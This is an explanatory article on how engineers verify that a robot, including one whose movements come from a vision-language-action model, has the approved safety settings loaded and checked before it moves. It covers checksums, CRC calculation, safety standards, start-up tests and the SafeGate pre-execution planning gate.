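# Verifying that a robot confirmed its safety constraints before starting motion

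## What must be shown before a robot moves

Pre-motion verification means confirming, before a robot's motors act, that its safety limits are in force and that the coming movement respects them. Some limits are safety settings, which are stored numbers such as a maximum speed or the outline of a permitted zone. The rest are written conditions that a command, plan or motion must satisfy before it is released, and a list of these is called a rule set. A pre-motion check is any test of the settings, command, plan or motion that finishes before the motors act. These checks matter more now that AI models compose some robots' movements on the spot, so nobody has seen those movements before the robot makes them.

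An engineer who reports that a robot "confirmed its safety constraints before it started moving" is making four separate claims, any of which can be false while the other three are true. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an instruction becomes motion.

### From an instruction to a turning motor

Suppose a hospital ward uses a wheeled robot with one arm, similar to real ones, to carry cups to patients. A nurse tells it to take a cup to bed 12. Its cameras and other sensors record the scene, and a model turns the images and the instruction into a proposed action. Each run of the model is called an inference. Many robots use a vision-language-action model for this. *VLALagBench* (2026) describes such a model as a vision-language model that encodes the pictures and words, joined to an "action expert" that predicts the robot's next movements. A single inference produces a short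 sequence of these movements, called an action chunk.

The model predicts actions in chunks because inference is slow. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, put one inference at 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the controllers in the joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. A chunk covering half a second to two seconds lets the robot keep moving while the model computes the next one. The robot can also switch to a new chunk before finishing the old one. In an example from *VLALagBench*, the model predicts ten actions and the robot executes five before switching. Zhang and Deng point out that nothing forces the new chunk to agree with the old one, so the motion can jump when the robot switches. Checking each chunk separately can miss that jump.

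The actions in a chunk are nearly always target positions for the joints or the hand at each moment. Software joins them into a trajectory, a path with timing, and passes it to the controller. There a servo loop compares the actual position with the target up to 1,000 times a second and converts the difference into torque, the turning force at the joint. A faster loop then sets the motor current. The model's output does not include the force, so a list of positions can look harmless and still lead to a hard shove. If a person's arm is in the way, the servo pushes harder as the gap between target and actual position grows, until something yields or a limit trips.

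A robot may also have more than one route to its motors. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model on a four-legged robot with an arm. The arm receives the whole chunk, ten actions at five per second, as one trajectory. The base accepts only instantaneous commands, so a separate program thread sends it commands 50 times a second and sets its velocity to zero between inferences. To block unsafe motion on such a robot, a safety check has to cover both routes.

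The hospital robot has four limits. Its arm may move at no more than 250 mm/s and its base at no more than 1.0 m/s, it must stay at least 0.5 m from people, and it must remain inside a permitted area. Its model proposes actions in chunks of 16, one every 50 milliseconds, so each chunk covers 0.8 seconds. At full speed the base travels 0.8 m during a chunk, which is more than the 0.5 m it must keep from people. Zhang and Deng call the model "blind" for the part of a chunk that the robot executes. If a patient steps out from behind a curtain a tenth of a second into the chunk, the remaining actions do not account for the patient.

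### Why approval at installation no longer covers each movement

A factory welding robot repeats a fixed program. The integrator, the firm that assembles and installs the system, can run the program, measure the speeds, fence off the area and sign off. That one approval covers every repetition as long as nobody changes anything. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint uses the industry terms "deterministic" for traditional industrial robots and "probabilistic" for humanoids that use AI for multiple jobs.

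The hospital robot, if it kept moving and finished every chunk, would start 4,500 new ones an hour. The installer saw none of them.

Approval at installation is still useful for some constraints. If a separate safety controller caps the base at 1.0 m/s whatever the model proposes, a good test of that cap on the first day holds for chunks nobody has seen, at least until somebody alters the controller. The distance rule depends on where the patient is now, so nobody can judge whether a command complies from the command alone, let alone months in advance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, makes the general point that the same command can have different physical consequences in different states.

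The model may change as well. Diligent Robotics (2026), whose delivery robot Moxi works in more than 25 US hospitals, advertises a model that learns from the whole fleet's experience and improves with software updates. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the company has also been developing an end-to-end action model for navigation and complex manipulation, which would bring Moxi closer to the invented robot. Eide and Holt (2026) argue in *ARC* that a robot that learns on site may be a substantively different machine 90 days after its assessment, which they call the "static certification problem". Their company, Wybe Labs, is proposing its own certification scheme and so has a stake in the diagnosis, but the diagnosis seems right because an assessment describes the system as it was when assessed.

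### Four claims in one sentence

For the hospital robot, "it confirmed its safety constraints" could mean any of the following:

1. The robot had loaded the right settings and rules.
2. The check evaluated them on this inference.
3. The motors could act only because the result was a pass.
4. The rules were enough to prevent harm.

"Right" in the first claim means the settings and rules the responsible people approved for this robot on this ward. Suppose a technician replaces a failed computer and restores last year's file, in which the arm limit is 200 mm/s instead of 250. The check runs on the current chunk, the motors wait for the result, and the slower arm hurts nobody. But the robot is running on settings nobody approved for it, and a file with a 400 mm/s limit would also go unnoticed. Comparing the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, with the approved value would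 reveal the mistake.

Now suppose the file is correct, but a software fault delivers the previous chunk's passing result a second time. The rules are good, and the gate, the component that releases or withholds motion, works as designed, opening on a pass and staying shut without one. But nothing tested the chunk that moved the arm, so if it was harmless, that was luck. Evidence that a chunk was tested has to tie a result to one particular inference. One source of such evidence is attestation, a statement signed by protected hardware about which program ran on it.

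The motors' dependence on the check is probably the easiest of the four to take for granted. Suppose the check examines the right chunk against the right rules and returns a pass before the arm starts, but it only logs the result and the controller never waits for it. The log would show a pass followed by motion, just as it would if the check could block motion, but the arm would have moved even if the check had failed. No number of successful deliveries can reveal the difference, because the two arrangements behave differently only when a check fails.

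Whether the rules were enough is a question about injuries, which safety engineers describe with standard terms. ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design* (2010), the international standard ISO 12100, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous situation as a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard". Scalding tea is a hazard even in an empty kitchen. It creates a hazardous situation once the robot sets it down within a patient's reach, and if the patient is burned, the burn is the harm. These definitions may change, because DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a revised draft that was open for comment until mid-September.

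In the tea case, the first three claims can all be true. The robot had the approved file, the check tested this chunk, and the gate opened only after the check passed. The robot kept to its speed limits, stayed inside the permitted area and stayed at least half a metre from everyone. The patient still drank the tea. All four limits concern speed, distance or place, so they don't cover the contents of the cup.

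Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, put the same difficulty into symbols. A plan takes the robot through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Let HS be the set of foreseeable hazardous situations for a command, given the scene and the person served. The command is operationally safe if no hazardous situation in HS occurs in any of those states:

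Safe ⇔ for every state sᵢ and every h in HS, h does not hold in sᵢ.

The definition is only as good as HS. If nobody thought to write a rule about hot tea, a plan that leaves hot tea beside a confused patient counts as safe. Obi and colleagues write that checking against written constraints finds what the engineer thought to look for and is "structurally blind to everything else". Whoever writes the specification has to supply the missing rules, because a more faithful check does not add them.

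### OpenGradient's promise

OpenGradient, a company working on verifiable AI computing, advertises something close to the engineer's sentence. Its post on robotics promises "confirmation that safety rules were followed before movement begins". According to the post, each decision can generate evidence that outsiders can check to confirm that the expected model ran, the input was authentic, the computation followed defined constraints and the output is genuine. The company's tools include protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, according to its product page. A zero-knowledge proof is a short mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, and it need not reveal the private inputs. A companion post, *The Problem with Robots Today*, contrasts this proof "at execution time" with audits after an incident.

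The promise concerns the second of the four claims, that the check evaluated the rules on this inference, and it holds only if the proved computation includes the rule check itself, with this chunk as its input. Proof that a model ran faithfully is equally valid for a safe chunk and a dangerous one, because a model can compute a bad movement without any arithmetic error.

A proof could also help with the first claim if it identified the exact rule set and somebody checked that it matched the approved one. The post lists tampering with the output before it reaches the motors as a risk, but a proof is data and cannot stop a motor from starting. An engineer still has to build a gate that holds the motors until a person or a system has checked the proof. The post does not address whether the rules are sufficient to prevent harm. It also describes no experiment on a robot, so its promise is best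 read as a statement of what the company thinks verifiable computing could do.

### Who asks for the evidence

The operator, here the hospital, has the most immediate need. Before a shift, staff want to know that the robot has the limits approved for their ward and will stay still if a check fails. They need a short answer they can act on, not a file of signatures. At present they may get neither. Eide and Holt write that hospitals deploy systems whose operational boundaries they cannot independently verify. Factories have somewhat more to rely on. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* tells buyers of industrial robot cells to expect a manual that covers the intended use and the limits of the range of motion. That expectation comes from an industrial standard, and the companion volume for the robots themselves, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare and service robots.

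An integrator needs more detail, and earlier. The model, the controller and the safety equipment may come from different suppliers, each with its own test results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that individually verified components can still fail as a system when their assumptions or interfaces do not match. Someone has to show that the gate covers every route to the motors, including a thread that drives only the base, and that all components interpret the units and zones in the settings file the same way.

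In the European Union, an inspector's legal powers will come from the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 (Intertek, 2025). Under the regulation, a machine must be able to identify its safety-relevant software at all times and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration (EUR-Lex). The log of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with varying autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer must ensure that those data are kept for a year. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that changes only through the manufacturer's updates is self-evolving. These clauses help an inspector establish what the robot had loaded and, to a lesser degree, what it decided, but they do not require a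 cryptographic proof of each inference.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation's safety annex. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says they are to apply by 2 August 2028.

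An accident investigator works backwards from the injury to a single chunk. The investigator needs to know what the sensors recorded, what the model proposed, which rules the check applied, what result it returned and when the motors started. The investigator also needs some assurance that nobody edited the record afterwards, since the people who kept it may be at fault. The EU logs may be of limited use because the Regulation provides for them "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses alone give a hospital's own investigator or a burned patient's lawyer no right to see them. In the tea case, even a perfect record would show a pass at every step, so the investigator would have to find the cause by checking the risk assessment for a missing hazard.

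## Confirming the safety settings and testing the safety functions at start-up

Someone has to decide which safety settings are right for a robot, and keep a record that identifies them, before anyone can confirm that the robot has loaded them. Makers of industrial robots have a fairly settled procedure for this. An engineer writes a configuration, tests it on the robot, signs a report that includes the configuration's checksum, and locks the configuration. When the robot next starts, a person or a device reads the checksum back and compares it with the approved one. If the two differ, the robot should not move, although several makers leave the customer to arrange this.

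### Approving and locking a configuration

ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes the procedure for SafeMove, software that monitors a robot arm's speed and position and stops the arm when it passes a limit. SafeMove runs on a safety controller inside the robot's main controller. An engineer enters the limits and zones in a PC program, then writes them to the safety controller, a step that requires a special user permission. The program produces a report that lists every parameter and shows the robot and its zones from above. The new configuration takes effect after a restart.

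The engineer then tests whether the limits work by deliberately exceeding them. To test a speed limit, the engineer programs a movement slightly faster than the maximum and confirms that the robot stops. To test a zone, the engineer moves the tool across the border at two or more points on each side, including the top and bottom. ABB recommends crossing at the highest permitted speed, because the robot starts braking only after it has crossed the border and the zone needs a margin for the stopping distance. If the hospital robot's arm used this system, it should stop during a movement at 260 mm/s but not at 240 mm/s.

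The engineer signs the report for each function tested, then compares the checksum in the report with the one on the robot's handheld control panel. A match shows that the signed report describes the configuration in the controller, and the engineer marks the configuration "Validated". The person responsible for safety then approves the validation and marks it "Locked", which takes a separate permission. Kollmorgen's *Validation*, part of the online help for the company's motor drives, similarly requires whoever validates the installation of the safety inputs and outputs to be independent of the people who designed the safety function. The system stores the date and the name of the user who validated the parameters.

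On an ABB robot, locking the safety configuration protects it from one type of restart that can otherwise delete it and install another from an add-in. The robot can still run with an unlocked configuration, but in automatic mode the controller displays a warning.

### Reading the checksum back

To find out whether the signed report still describes the robot this morning, someone has to read the checksum again.

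ABB provides a function that reads this number from within a robot program. A safety PLC, an industrial computer that runs safety logic, can then compare it with the expected number. This is convenient, but the number reaches the safety PLC through an ordinary robot program. If that program sent a stored copy of the expected number instead of a fresh reading, the two would match every time, whatever the safety controller had loaded.

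Yaskawa Motoman uses separate status bits for different types of file. One covers ten groups of parameters, including those for the motors and the safety functions. Another covers the safety logic, and a third covers files such as speed limits, motion ranges and tool data. If a bit changes, staff know which files to reload or investigate. The company suggests sending these bits over the safety network to signal that something critical has changed and the robot cannot start. But it leaves that logic to the user, and someone must first enable the check in a menu, a requirement the company admits "is not documented well". It also warns against letting any user make changes and then clear the bits.

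On a Techman robot, which Omron also sells, people check the safety settings by comparing a short code, such as FE55, shown in the bar at the top of the screen. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* explains that the code changes when somebody alters and saves the safety settings, and presents it as a quick check for users who have modified settings or typed them into another robot. A nurse could compare the four characters with a card on the wall, but I expect few people would look closely after the code had matched every morning for a few hundred days.

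Software can read the safety checksum of a Universal Robots arm over the network, according to a contributor to *Safety Checksum*, a thread on the company's user forum. The checksum occupies the first four bytes of a data package that the company had not yet documented. The robot sends the package only if the controller has applied the safety settings, so a start-up program should treat a missing package as a mismatch.

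Kollmorgen's drives come closest to blocking motion by default. Each drive has an identifier, the SafeID. If the SafeID has not been validated when the drive starts, the drive displays a message and stays in its safe state. A technician compares the identifier with the paperwork and presses a button twice within ten seconds to accept it. A safety PLC can also validate the identifier over the network by checking it against the address stored for that drive.

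The hospital robot could combine these ideas by keeping its motors off at power-up while a safety PLC reads the checksum and compares it with the value in the current report. If the two match, the PLC would permit the next start-up step. If they differ or the PLC gets no answer, it would keep the motors off and record both numbers.

The expected value should be stored outside the robot's backup, with the signed report. Otherwise, the technician who restored last year's file might also restore last year's expected value from the same backup, and the two would match. ABB says that a configuration restored from a backup needs no new validation because it is identical to the one saved, but the saved configuration may not be the one the ward approved most recently.

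### How a cyclic redundancy check works

Yaskawa Motoman and Kollmorgen use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum calculated by division. *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO 19014-4, 2020) describes the method for messages between control units. The sender treats the whole message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares its remainder with the attached one. The same method works for a settings file, except that the engineer who approved the file takes the sender's place and the comparison may happen months later.

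The division is simpler than ordinary long division because nothing carries over from one column to the next. To subtract, write 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they match. The arm limit of 250 is 11111010 in binary. With 1011 as the divisor, the remainder has three digits, so the calculation starts by adding three zeros to the end of the number. Then the divisor goes under the leftmost 1 and the subtraction repeats until only the last three digits can be anything but zero:

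```
11111010000
1011
-----------
01001010000
 1011
-----------
00010010000
   1011
-----------
00000100000
     1011
-----------
00000001100
       1011
-----------
00000000111
```

The checksum of 250 is 111. Last year's limit of 200 gives 010, so comparing checksums would reveal the technician's mistake. The comparison would also reveal a limit of 400, which gives 100, but not a limit of 401, which gives 111, the same as 250.

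Such coincidences are common here because three binary digits (bits) allow only eight remainders. If a fault scrambles a file at random, the new remainder matches the old one about one time in eight. For a CRC of r bits, the chance is 1 in 2ʳ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. The Techman code has 16 bits if its four characters are hexadecimal digits, as FE55 suggests. The code on a Universal Robots arm has four bytes, or 32 bits.

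A CRC detects small changes more reliably than chance would suggest. With a properly chosen divisor, an r-bit CRC catches every change that lies within r neighbouring bits. If the file stores the arm limit as a 16-bit number and only that number has changed, a 16-bit CRC will always detect the change.

The odds look different when a robot relies on a CRC for messages that it sends many times a second. ISO 19014-4 includes a formula for the chance R that an error in a message goes unnoticed:

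R(p) ≈ (1/2ʳ) × Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = d to n.

Here n is the message length in bits, p is the chance that any one bit arrives wrong, and d is the smallest number of wrong bits that the CRC can miss. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. The sum is the chance that at least d bits are wrong, and the fraction in front is the share of those messages that still pass the CRC.

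Suppose a sensor sends 100 messages a second, each 64 bits long including a 16-bit CRC, and the CRC catches any error of up to three bits. Unless engineers have better evidence, they should take p, the probability that a bit is wrong, as 0.01. About 0.4% of messages then have four or more wrong bits, and one in 65,536 of those passes the CRC check, so the receiver accepts a corrupted message about once every 46 hours. A p of 0.01 is deliberately pessimistic, and the standard quotes another standard that calls it unrealistic for an industrial network. The calculation still shows that a 16-bit code can be far too short for a busy data link even if it is adequate for a comparison made once a day.

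### Deliberate changes

All these odds assume that the change is accidental. Somebody who wants a faster arm can try speed limits of 400, 401 and so on until one matches the original checksum. A longer CRC does not prevent deliberate tampering, because the calculation is public and easy to reverse. If a settings file contains 32 neighbouring bits that the robot ignores, perhaps in a comment field, an intruder can raise the speed limit and then calculate the values of those bits that restore the original 32-bit CRC.

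A cryptographic hash prevents this trick. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file into a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. If the file and its approved fingerprint are on the same computer, the intruder can still replace both. A digital signature lets the robot detect the replacement. The responsible person signs the fingerprint with a secret key that is never stored on the robot, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

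Signatures do not solve the technician's problem, though, because a valid signature on last year's file is still valid now. The robot also needs a way to check which version is current, such as a version number that may only increase or a list of approved fingerprints that staff keep up to date.

Attestation is meant for cases where an intruder controls the software that reports the checksum and can make it report the approved value while the robot runs on other settings.

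### What the standards require

Clause 5 of ISO 19014-4 has the most explicit list of protections for stored settings. The standard applies to earth-moving machinery, so it does not bind the maker of a ward robot, but such a robot can lose a setting in the same ways as an excavator. The standard requires manufacturers to control the range of valid inputs, corruption before and after a transfer, errors during the transfer, the effects of an incomplete transfer, and faults in the tool that writes the settings. It also requires them to prevent unauthorised changes.

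Each protection catches a different mistake. A range check rejects an arm limit of 25,000 mm/s but accepts 400 mm/s if the arm can physically move that fast. Protection against incomplete transfers matters when a cable comes loose after the robot has received new speed limits but not the zones that go with them. The clause does not explicitly require anyone to read the settings back, but doing so is an obvious way to find corruption after a transfer. ISO also requires engineers to test the protections by trying the minimum, maximum and representative values of each safety-related parameter, entering invalid values to see how the software reacts, and confirming that it blocks unauthorised changes. Cybersecurity is outside the standard's scope, so the clause offers little help against the intruder with the comment field.

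ISO 13849-1, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, covers a wider range of machines. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), explains what changed in the standard's latest edition. Setting parameters through software now has its own subsection, which gives more information on what can cause wrong settings and more detailed requirements for documenting the process. It covers only manual changes by authorised people, for example with a special configuration tool. If the hospital's fleet server sent new limits to every robot overnight, the subsection would not cover the transfer, and the manufacturer would have to justify it some other way. DGUV adds that the software section has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The standard also leaves IT security to other documents.

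ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025, also applies to industrial robots. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, the revision clarified the requirements for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on controls working correctly. It also divided robots into two classes for those requirements and specified a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. The revision added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the safety of industrial robots. This scope is sensible and seems to include tampering with a speed limit.

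The standard does not bind the maker of the hospital robot, although ANSI notes that its principles can be useful for robots outside its scope. Manufacturers also take time to update their products to new editions. ABB's 2025 manual still lists the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 and the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 among the standards the company designed SafeMove to meet.

### What a matching checksum can miss

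A checksum covers only the data used to compute it. The hospital robot has an arm from one supplier, a base from another and, say, a laser scanner that detects people. Someone could shrink the scanner's protective field from 0.5 m to 0.2 m without changing any setting in the arm.

A user raised nearly the same case in *Get safety configuration unique identifier via script*, another thread on the Universal Robots forum. They wanted a program to compare the arm's checksum with the one from the risk assessment, and asked whether the checksum would change if an external scanner's settings changed. The reply was that it would not, because the checksum covers the robot's own safety settings and the robot does not read the configuration of external devices.

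MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists five checksums for the MiR250, a mobile robot: one for the safety PLC and two each for the front and rear scanners. To check them, a technician connects a laptop to the robot's network and opens the scanner manufacturer's software, so this procedure suits commissioning or an audit better than a daily check. An automatic start-up check on the hospital robot would have to collect the same kind of list without a technician, and stop the start-up if any device failed to respond.

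Intact settings can also be loaded into the wrong machine. Kollmorgen gives the example of parameters that are valid for an elevator drive but not for the drive of a paper machine. The CRC is correct in both places because the file has not changed. Kollmorgen therefore joins the drive's SafeID to the CRC and has a person confirm that the whole set suits the application. Closely related robots can pose the same problem. MiR's *Safety configuration file* for the MiR600 and MiR1350 gives the two models different configuration files, and all five checksums differ. A hospital with both a tall and a short version of its robot should record the correct checksum for each serial number, because a single list of acceptable checksums would let either robot start with the other's file.

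A robot's safety controller can also have the right file but the wrong position for the arm. If that position is off by 20 cm, even a correctly defined zone gives little protection. ABB's safety controller therefore has to synchronise with the robot before it can supervise positions. The operator moves the arm to a known position, and the controller compares the joint positions it calculates with stored values. A match confirms, among other things, that the controller is connected to the right arm and has the right calibration. ABB warns that synchronising can jeopardise safety if nobody checks by eye that the arm is really in that position.

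Software changes are harder to judge than changes to the settings themselves. When somebody upgrades ABB's robot software through the normal function, the safety configuration and its checksum stay the same, and the controller locks the configuration automatically. But ABB requires a new validation after anybody installs a new version of the safety controller's own software, and a start-up check that compares only the configuration's checksum could miss that change. ABB provides a separate function that reads the safety controller's software version, so it makes sense to compare both the version and the checksum. The rule is stricter for ABB's safety PLCs. ABB's *checklist safety application program* requires someone to test every part of the safety application again on the finished machine if operations such as copying or importing a safety module after validation lead to a new CRC.

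### Testing the functions themselves

The emergency stop may fail even if every checksum matches. A wire that broke overnight or a worn brake does not alter any file, so someone has to operate the safety functions and watch what happens.

Universal Robots' *Pre-Use Assessment* lists the tests for its arms. The tester presses each emergency stop button and checks that the robot stops and its brakes engage. The tester then checks that the safeguard input, which connects devices such as light curtains and scanners, also stops the motion. If the installation has a reset button, the robot must not resume until somebody presses it. The tester also checks that the robot enters and leaves reduced mode, which applies stricter limits, at the right boundaries. Other tests cover the mode switches, the handheld enabling device and the signals that indicate to other machines whether the robot is moving.

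On the hospital robot, a tester could drive the base slowly towards a colleague and confirm that it stops at least 0.5 m away, then move it across the border of a patient bay and check that the lower speed limit takes effect. A useful test needs an expected result. According to DGUV, the specification of each safety function must now include the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the permitted response time and the conditions for a restart. The tester can then check that the robot stops within the permitted time. DGUV also explains that the controller must look for a change in the reset button's signal, so a button that someone has taped down should not restart the robot.

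Universal Robots requires its tests before the first use and after any modification, not at every start. A ward could repeat the quick ones each morning, but pressing every button and walking through every zone takes time, and staff under pressure may skip tests that never find a problem. The tests that the robot can run alone are therefore worth automating.

Brakes are a good candidate for a start-up test. They hold the arm up when the motors lose power, which matters if the arm is holding a hot drink above a patient. ABB's cyclic brake check tests the brakes one after another, taking 10 to 15 seconds for each, so a six-joint arm needs about 60 to 90 seconds. The arm normally moves only a few centimetres during the check, but it must be away from people. The customer sets the longest permitted interval between checks, from 2 to 720 hours.

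If a brake fails or the interval runs out, the controller limits the robot to 250 mm/s until a check succeeds, unless the customer has chosen to receive only a warning. That limit severely restricts a fast factory robot, but the hospital robot's arm is already limited to 250 mm/s, so it would keep moving at its usual speed with a faulty brake. On this robot, a failed brake check should prevent the arm from starting.

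ABB also has an optional function that supervises the arm's load. After a restart, the safety controller treats the load as unknown. An operator must select a load and have the robot lift it straight up at a set speed. During the lift, the controller compares the forces in the joints with those it predicts for each load on its list. The robot cannot return to automatic operation until the load passes this check in a manual, reduced-speed mode. This check could expose a wrong assumption about the cup's weight, but it would not detect whether the tea is hot or cold.

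Another maintenance test checks the contactors, the heavy switches that connect power to the motors. The tester triggers a protective stop and then tries to turn the motors on again. If the motors come on, the robot can show a stop on its screen without cutting the power. Testing whether the gate blocks motion after a failed software check goes beyond this test, because the tester has to inject a fault.

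### How often to test a single safety channel

How often a safety function needs testing depends partly on its design. ISO 13849 sorts designs into categories by their structure and how well they withstand faults. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) illustrates the categories from the standard's 2015 edition with example circuits.

In Category 2, one channel carries out the safety function. For the hospital robot, the channel could be a scanner that detects a person, a processor that commands a stop, and a contactor that cuts the power. Separate test equipment checks this channel at intervals. If it finds a fault, it uses its own output to bring the robot to a safe state or give a warning. Between tests, a single dangerous fault can disable the safety function without anyone noticing.

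ABB chose Category 3 for SafeMove. This category has two channels, and a single fault in either must not cause the loss of the safety function. SafeMove compares the motor position that the main computer commanded with the position that the drive measured, and two processors make the calculations in parallel. This requires more hardware, but protection no longer depends on a test finding a fault before the next person approaches the robot.

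For Category 2, the 2023 edition requires tests at least 100 times as often as demands on the safety function, with an exception that permits a ratio of 25. A demand is any occasion when the function must act, such as a patient stepping into the robot's path. If a fault occurs at a random moment and the next test finds it, the fault goes undetected for half the interval between tests on average. With 100 tests per demand, the chance of a demand during that time is about ½ × 1/100, or 0.5%. At a ratio of 25, it is about 2%.

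Suppose the hospital robot has to stop for a person ten times an hour. A Category 2 scanner channel would then need 1,000 tests an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, to reach 100 tests per demand. Testing the channel only at the start of each eight-hour shift would leave about 80 demands between tests, and after a fault the robot would on average fail to stop for 40 people before the next test. If staff need the emergency stop only once a month and test it at the start of three shifts a day, they make about 90 tests per demand, a little short of 100.

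Instead of testing the channel frequently, designers can test it at the moment of demand, provided the test finishes in time to prevent the hazard. For example, the test equipment might watch the wheels after the processor orders a stop and cut the power through a second switch if the wheels do not slow down. This would catch a stuck contactor but not a blind scanner, because a blind scanner never causes the processor to order a stop.

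DGUV explains that the tests must detect at least 60% of dangerous failures in each part of the channel (input, logic and output). The test equipment's average time to a dangerous failure must be more than half that of the channel it tests. A design that just meets the 60% minimum can leave two in five dangerous failures undetected, however often the tests run.

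## Checking the command and the plan against written rules

A robot that has passed every start-up test can still receive a bad instruction. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that an instruction with no harmful words in it can still lead to a hazardous action. For example, "Bring the cup to the patient" is usually harmless if the cup holds water, but it can be dangerous if the cup holds scalding tea or if the patient must not drink before surgery. Somebody should notice these hazards before the robot plans any movement, and a filter for violent language will not catch them.

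SafeGate, Obi and colleagues' system, looks for such hazards in six stages. It lists the hazards, matches them to human-written rules, decides whether to accept the command, turns the rules into conditions, checks the plan against those conditions and monitors the robot as it carries out the plan. The plan must be a list of named steps, such as "pick up the cup". The hospital robot's model produces chunks of movements instead, so the robot would need a separate planner to break an errand into steps and give them to the model one at a time.

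### Listing the hazards

A language model makes the list. It receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person served and a statement of what the robot can do. It then considers four categories of hazard at three levels, first from the command alone, then with the scene added, then with the person added. This gives twelve cells. For the cup, the model might fill them like this:

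| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | A hot drink could spill | A moving arm could frighten someone | The gripper could crush the cup | Someone could drink it later, unsupervised |
| With the scene | A visitor is standing in the aisle | The curtain around the bed is closed | Two cups are on the counter | The bedside table also holds a medical pump |
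| With the person | The patient may have trouble swallowing | The patient may be confused at night | The patient may be unable to reach the cup | The patient may be fasting before surgery |

The model records how each hazard could cause harm, how severe it is, whether the robot can prevent it, and the model's confidence level. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones. The prompt includes an instruction to flag unknown facts about the person instead of assuming that they are safe.

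The next stage matches each hazard to a template in a library. A template for hot liquids might require a lid on the container, and the software would fill in "cup" as the container and "patient in bed 12" as the recipient. Obi and colleagues wrote the first templates for use in homes, drawing on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. A hospital hazard such as giving a drink to a patient who is fasting before surgery would probably have no template, and SafeGate would flag it as "unbound".

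### Authorise, defer or reject

An ordinary program, with no language model in it, makes the decision. It works down a list of rules and stops at the first one that applies:

1. R1: reject the command if a hazard of high or critical severity cannot be prevented.
2. R1b: ask a question if it is unknown whether such a hazard can be prevented.
3. R2: stop and request a new template if any hazard has none.
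4. R3: ask a question if a critical fact is missing.
5. R3b: ask a question if the model listed a critical hazard but was unsure about it.
6. R4: otherwise, authorise the command.

Asking a question and requesting a template both count as deferring. A nurse can answer a question, but a missing template blocks the command until somebody adds it to the library.

Suppose the nurse says "bring the cup to the patient" when the robot's only information is that there is an adult in bed 12. The model lists a possible high-severity scald and a lid that would prevent it, so neither R1 nor R1b applies. It also lists the danger of giving a drink to a fasting patient. The library has no template for this danger, so R2 applies and the robot stops. Somebody then writes a template that requires the patient's record to permit drinking.

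When the nurse repeats the command, every hazard has a template, but the model has marked the contents of the cup as a critical unknown. R3 applies, so the robot asks what is in the cup. The nurse says it is cold water. The model repeats its analysis with that answer, and the program reaches R4.

The program always gives the same decision for the same list, but the labels on the list come from the language model. If the model rates an unpreventable scald as moderate instead of high, R1 does not apply, and the program may authorise the command.

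### Turning hazards into conditions and checking the plan

After authorising a command, SafeGate gathers the conditions from the matching templates into a "task safety contract". Some are invariants, which must hold throughout the task. For the cup, an invariant could be that the robot stays at least 0.5 m from everyone. Others are guards, which must hold just before a particular action. For instance, the patient's record must permit drinking before the robot sets the cup down. The contract also contains abort conditions, which describe dangers that must never occur, such as the cup tipping over.

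If the plan's actions a₁, …, aₙ take the robot through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the plan satisfies the contract when:

- every invariant holds in every state sᵢ;
- for every action aᵢ that has a guard, the guard holds in the state before it, sᵢ₋₁;
- no abort condition holds in any state sᵢ.

The software checks that each condition uses only terms the system recognises. Obi and colleagues say that an unknown term generates a warning, but not that it stops the process, so somebody should read the warnings in case a misspelt condition has no effect.

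A planner based on a language model then receives the contract in plain words and writes the steps: drive to the counter, pick up the cup, drive to bed 12, set the cup on the bedside table. Before the robot moves, a verifier checks these steps by symbolic execution. It keeps a record of where the robot and the objects are, what the robot is holding, which objects are hot or sealed, and how far away people are, and updates it as if each step had succeeded. If the record shows that the patient may not drink, the guard fails at the last step. The planner can then try again, but if it still fails after a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command.

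SafeGate runs these checks with Z3, a solver program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Solvers usually check a plan by testing whether it could run while one of its conditions is broken. If the solver proves this is impossible, the plan passes.

That result depends on the scene description, which does not include a visitor who walks in a minute later. SafeGate's last stage therefore repeats the checks with current data while the robot works. It evaluates guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. If it finds a violation, the monitor stops the robot and refuses all further actions.

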